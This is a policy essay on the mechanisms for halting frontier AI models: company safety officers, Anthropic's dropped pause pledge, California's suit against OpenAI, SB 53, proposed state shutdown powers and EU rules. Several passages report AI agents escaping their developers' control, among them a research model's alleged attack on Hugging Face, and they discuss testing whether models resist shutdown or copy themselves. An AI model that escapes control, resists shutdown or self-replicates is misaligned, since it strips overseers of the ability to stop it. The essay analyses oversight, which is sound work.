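The public also sees only some of the cases. If a safety officer tells developers in March that she won't approve a model without better safeguards, and they add them by May, the model launches on time and nobody announces a halt. Getting safeguards added early may be the most useful thing a reviewer can do, but it won't appear in a list of public halts, so the list will make effective reviewers seem inactive.

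Failures can stay hidden in the same way. An officer might mention a concern to the chief executive, see that he is annoyed, and drop it without ever filing a refusal for him to override. From outside, this would look the same as the case in which the developers fixed the problem.

Companies also choose which stops to publicise. Suppose a company halts 20 pieces of work in a year, ten because its executives want to and ten because reviewers insist. It announces eight of the executives' halts, which make its leaders look responsible, and one of the reviewers'. Outsiders would believe that executives had chosen eight of nine halts, when they had chosen half. From the announcements alone, outsiders could not distinguish this company from one that made only nine halts, eight chosen by executives and one forced by reviewers, and announced them all.

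For this reason, facts that a company had little choice but to disclose deserve extra weight. Kolter and Murati testified under oath, and securities law gave Anthropic a reason to tell investors about its delay a month before Amodei's essay. The India test became public because a former employee talked about it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to report when and how its committee has required safeguards or delayed releases. Even a short list of these cases would help if it included what the committee first asked for and what executives first proposed, because the difference would show whether anyone had given way.

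Anthropic's decision in January could show who is able to stop a training run if the people involved disagree. If Amodei says the security work is finished and training starts, outsiders will learn little about this. They would learn much more if the Responsible Scaling Officer publicly said the work was not finished and the computers then stayed idle.

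## Rivals, law and outside enforcement

A release board can stop its own company's work but not a rival's. If rivals carry on, a company that halts may lose its lead while the danger remains. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

According to GovAI, Anthropic previously promised the public that it would hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable. A safety officer who wanted to refuse a model could point to that promise, but now has to argue for an expensive delay without it.

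### The argument against pausing alone

As GovAI explains it, the argument in Anthropic's new policy has four premises:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. A company that stops to build safeguards will fall behind if the others don't stop.
3. Less responsible developers may then take the lead.
4. A company that has fallen behind loses its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

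Anthropic concludes that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on the length of the pause. If the leading companies are a few months apart, a company that paused for a year would lose its lead, but one that paused for two weeks probably wouldn't. The fourth is plausible because researchers learn most about dangerous models by working with them, although Apollo Research and METR study models they did not build.

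Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that the pause would increase the danger from rivals by more than it reduces the company's own. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe over some period and its rivals' models carry 4%, for a total of about 5%. A pause removes Anthropic's 1%. The rivals' 4% exists whether or not Anthropic pauses, so it is not a reason against pausing. If the rivals' risk rises to 4.5% in Anthropic's absence, the pause still makes the world safer, and it does harm only if their risk rises above 5%.

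Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds some practical reasons for the change. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

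Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised to wait for such protection might be delayed for years.

GovAI reports that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, because crossing a threshold would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The same problem arises with any rule that burdens a company for reporting bad news about itself. Dropping the pause is one way to solve it, and having an outsider decide whether the model has crossed the threshold is another.

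### How much the pledge was worth

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate if that happened.

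Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the February policy, it begins with the safeguards it already has and adopts stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to the same safeguards, but the burden of proof has moved from people at Anthropic who want to lower protection to those who want to raise it.

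### Objections to dropping it

Critics object that when a company drops a promise because it has become inconvenient, all its later promises become less believable. GovAI reports that many people had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. There is reason to ask whether, in a close race with rivals, Anthropic would keep to its new 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor.

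GovAI's researchers answer that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its models added. They were also less worried about losing the pledge because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their answer is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but in giving it they also concede that the pledge had not been very credible.

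A pause might also prompt others to stop. In the example above, suppose a pause by Anthropic alone would raise the total risk from 5% to 5.5%, but a pause that its rivals joined would cut it to 1%. Pausing would then be worthwhile if there was more than about an 11% chance that they would join.

Anthropic's own history partly supports this objection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and 11 companies have now followed it. But a company gives up much less by publishing a document than by stopping work, so these companies might not copy a pause. Ambiguous tests would also make a pause less persuasive. Even so, a costly pause would show that Anthropic took the danger seriously. GovAI expects a much weaker reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended deployment anyway.

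The objection to the third premise is that Anthropic is judging its own rivals. Every leading company can tell itself that it is more careful than the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. There is little outside evidence of a large difference between them. An assessment of 12 frameworks at the end of 2025 put Anthropic level with three other companies on commitments to halt. Apollo's researchers found that every leading developer had temporarily lost control of its models in 2026. Anthropic might still be the most careful of them, but its executives are poorly placed to judge. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some decisions that rest on comparisons with rivals, are also part of Anthropic's own structure.

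The argument is a good reason for a company not to promise an indefinite pause on its own, but a poor reason to resist a halt of a few weeks. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks in November, nine months after dropping the pledge.

GovAI also pointed out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Dario Amodei's November proposals for legislation largely answered this point.

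### What a law can change

A law can discourage companies from overriding a safety officer by punishing those that do. It can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. It can also require rivals to stop under the same conditions, so that each company loses less by delaying. Only the third approach directly addresses Anthropic's argument.

### California's hold over OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first gained leverage over OpenAI through its charity. The state could have opposed the company's restructuring, but Bonta agreed not to in return for the promises in the October 2025 memorandum. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI has since completed the restructuring, so he can no longer threaten to block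 it. If OpenAI broke a promise, he would have to notice the breach and go to court.

According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a coalition wrote to Bonta before OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public. The coalition asked him to assess whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provided enough independent oversight of the charity's assets.

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the Foundation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

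The state makes two claims, neither for breach of the memorandum. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it removed safeguards from experimental models and failed to follow its own internal policies. The second claim is that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

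The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, the state had trouble learning what OpenAI's safety staff knew, even with subpoena power.

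No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

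Pusateri's complaint that OpenAI is being singled out matters even if OpenAI broke the law, because a court order that binds only OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue. This is the situation Anthropic describes in its argument. Bonta may widen the case, since he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

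The state wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would pay $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled.

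The court order could help a safety officer more than the fines. If a judge required OpenAI to test its models safely, an executive who overrode a warning about unsafe testing would risk contempt of court, and the officer's written objection would be damaging evidence against the company. Executives would have a strong reason to take such an objection seriously, but also a reason to discourage anyone from writing one.

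Another drawback of suing companies over misleading promises is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic's revised policy describes its new safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Companies may write more of their policies this way if courts enforce only firm promises.

### SB 53 and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

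SB 53 requires a company to have some review process but lets it decide who has the final say. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not, as far as anyone knows. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that much of what happened in July fell outside this definition.

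The whistleblower rules may help a safety officer more. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on the reports every quarter.

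If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is valuable when managers give their reasons only orally. But the protected recipients do not include outside research groups, so the protection would probably not cover an employee who took a concern to METR.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. The law's effect depends partly on how the state carries it out. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in doing so will influence AI governance across the United States and abroad.

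### California's proposed power to shut a model down

In November 2026 California's government proposed going much further. The state would set basic safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap the recursive self-improvement that Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for some of this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

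The state would license the testing organisations, which would have enough access to examine the models and would send regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a company to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, although the company could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

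The proposal would reverse the usual order by stopping the model before the argument takes place. In the present lawsuit, Bonta filed his complaint four months after the attack and must still persuade a judge before OpenAI has to change anything.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a California plan for shutting down AI systems. Companies and their cloud providers would prepare procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check these procedures and whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other computers. The company would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only if the company failed or refused to act. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

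OpenAI had no complete list of the copies in use when it tried to stop its model in July, so regularly rehearsing a shutdown would be useful even if the state never ordered one. But officials can't halt a model they don't know is dangerous, and OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended. Independent testers might have noticed sooner if they had been testing the research model and not only products.

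The proposals are recommendations that the legislature would have to approve. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with legislators to turn them into law. The plan concedes that a model already running on other people's servers would be difficult to stop.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. An earlier version of the bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given a safety officer a legal ground for refusing a release. The final law omits that prohibition. Neither New York nor California requires companies to report when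 executives override a safety officer.

Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers. An outside audit can show whether a company followed its own procedures, which a published framework alone can't show. Audits are less useful for stopping the release of a particular model, because auditors usually examine what a company has already done.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the governments discussed here. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the directors who oversee the risks to the staff who manage them and those who provide independent assurance. This resembles the three lines model. The companies also agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

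The code gets its force from the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can therefore block a model from outside the company, though this power mainly covers models that companies sell or offer in Europe. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was not meant for release, so the Commission might have had little authority over it.

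In the earlier example, a company respected an eight-week halt only if an override would cost it at least $600 million. The table compares each instrument's fines with that figure.

| Instrument | Largest fine | What a $600 million fine would require |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 120,000 violations by two defendants |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 600 violations |
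| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 201 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if greater | One violation by a company with turnover of $20 billion |
| White House accord | None | Not possible |

American state fines are too small by themselves to change a decision about a major model, but a finding against a company might also frighten customers or lead to private lawsuits.

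### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", although it has no legal force.

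The board committee would add little at OpenAI, which already has one with a contractual right of approval. It could matter more at companies that leave release decisions to executives, if directors had the power to stop a model and the information they needed to use that power. If the promise to create a committee were vague, a company could also meet it with one that only hears reports.

An agreement among rivals could in principle solve the problem that Anthropic describes, because each company would slow down only if the others did. Each would need to be able to see that the others were complying. The external auditors could show this if they published comparable findings, but a company that ignored them would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

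KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and investors in San Francisco as enthusiastic about the White House's hands-off policy. Newsom called the policy "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

### Who should be able to block a model

Supporters of self-governance can point out that a company's own staff know its models best and can stop one within minutes. Better design could give their decisions more weight. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board to approve models above a certain capability, or commit to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. Both changes would cost little, but even a well-designed board works for a company that loses money when it delays a release, and its rivals don't have to delay theirs.

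Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. The US securities industry has had something similar for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI body, like FINRA, might be able to update its rules faster than a legislature and hire specialists at market salaries. However, most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. If an AI body lacked similar backing, a developer that disliked a decision could leave. The largest companies might also write standards that suited themselves, and competition law may limit how far rivals can agree to delay their products.

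Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. This is the most direct answer to the argument against a company pausing alone, because a company would lose much less by obeying a rule that also bound its rivals. Such a rule would also suit Anthropic, which can afford compliance costs that a smaller competitor might not, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. More seriously, an American law can't bind a developer that works and sells entirely abroad, so some competitive pressure would remain. Some members of Congress have proposed the more modest step of requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

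Sceptics of government vetting question whether officials would use the power well. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence. An agency that answers to politicians might clear a model because the president wanted it, or block one because its maker had criticised him.

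States have conflicts of interest too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but the money might still make a governor hesitate before shutting down either company's main product.

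Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal can protect a regulator's independence, much as they can a safety officer's. Giving officials enough knowledge to act in time would be harder. A government could have stopped the Hugging Face attack on 11 July 2026 only if somebody at OpenAI had understood what the agents were doing and told officials, or if an outside tester had been watching the same machines.
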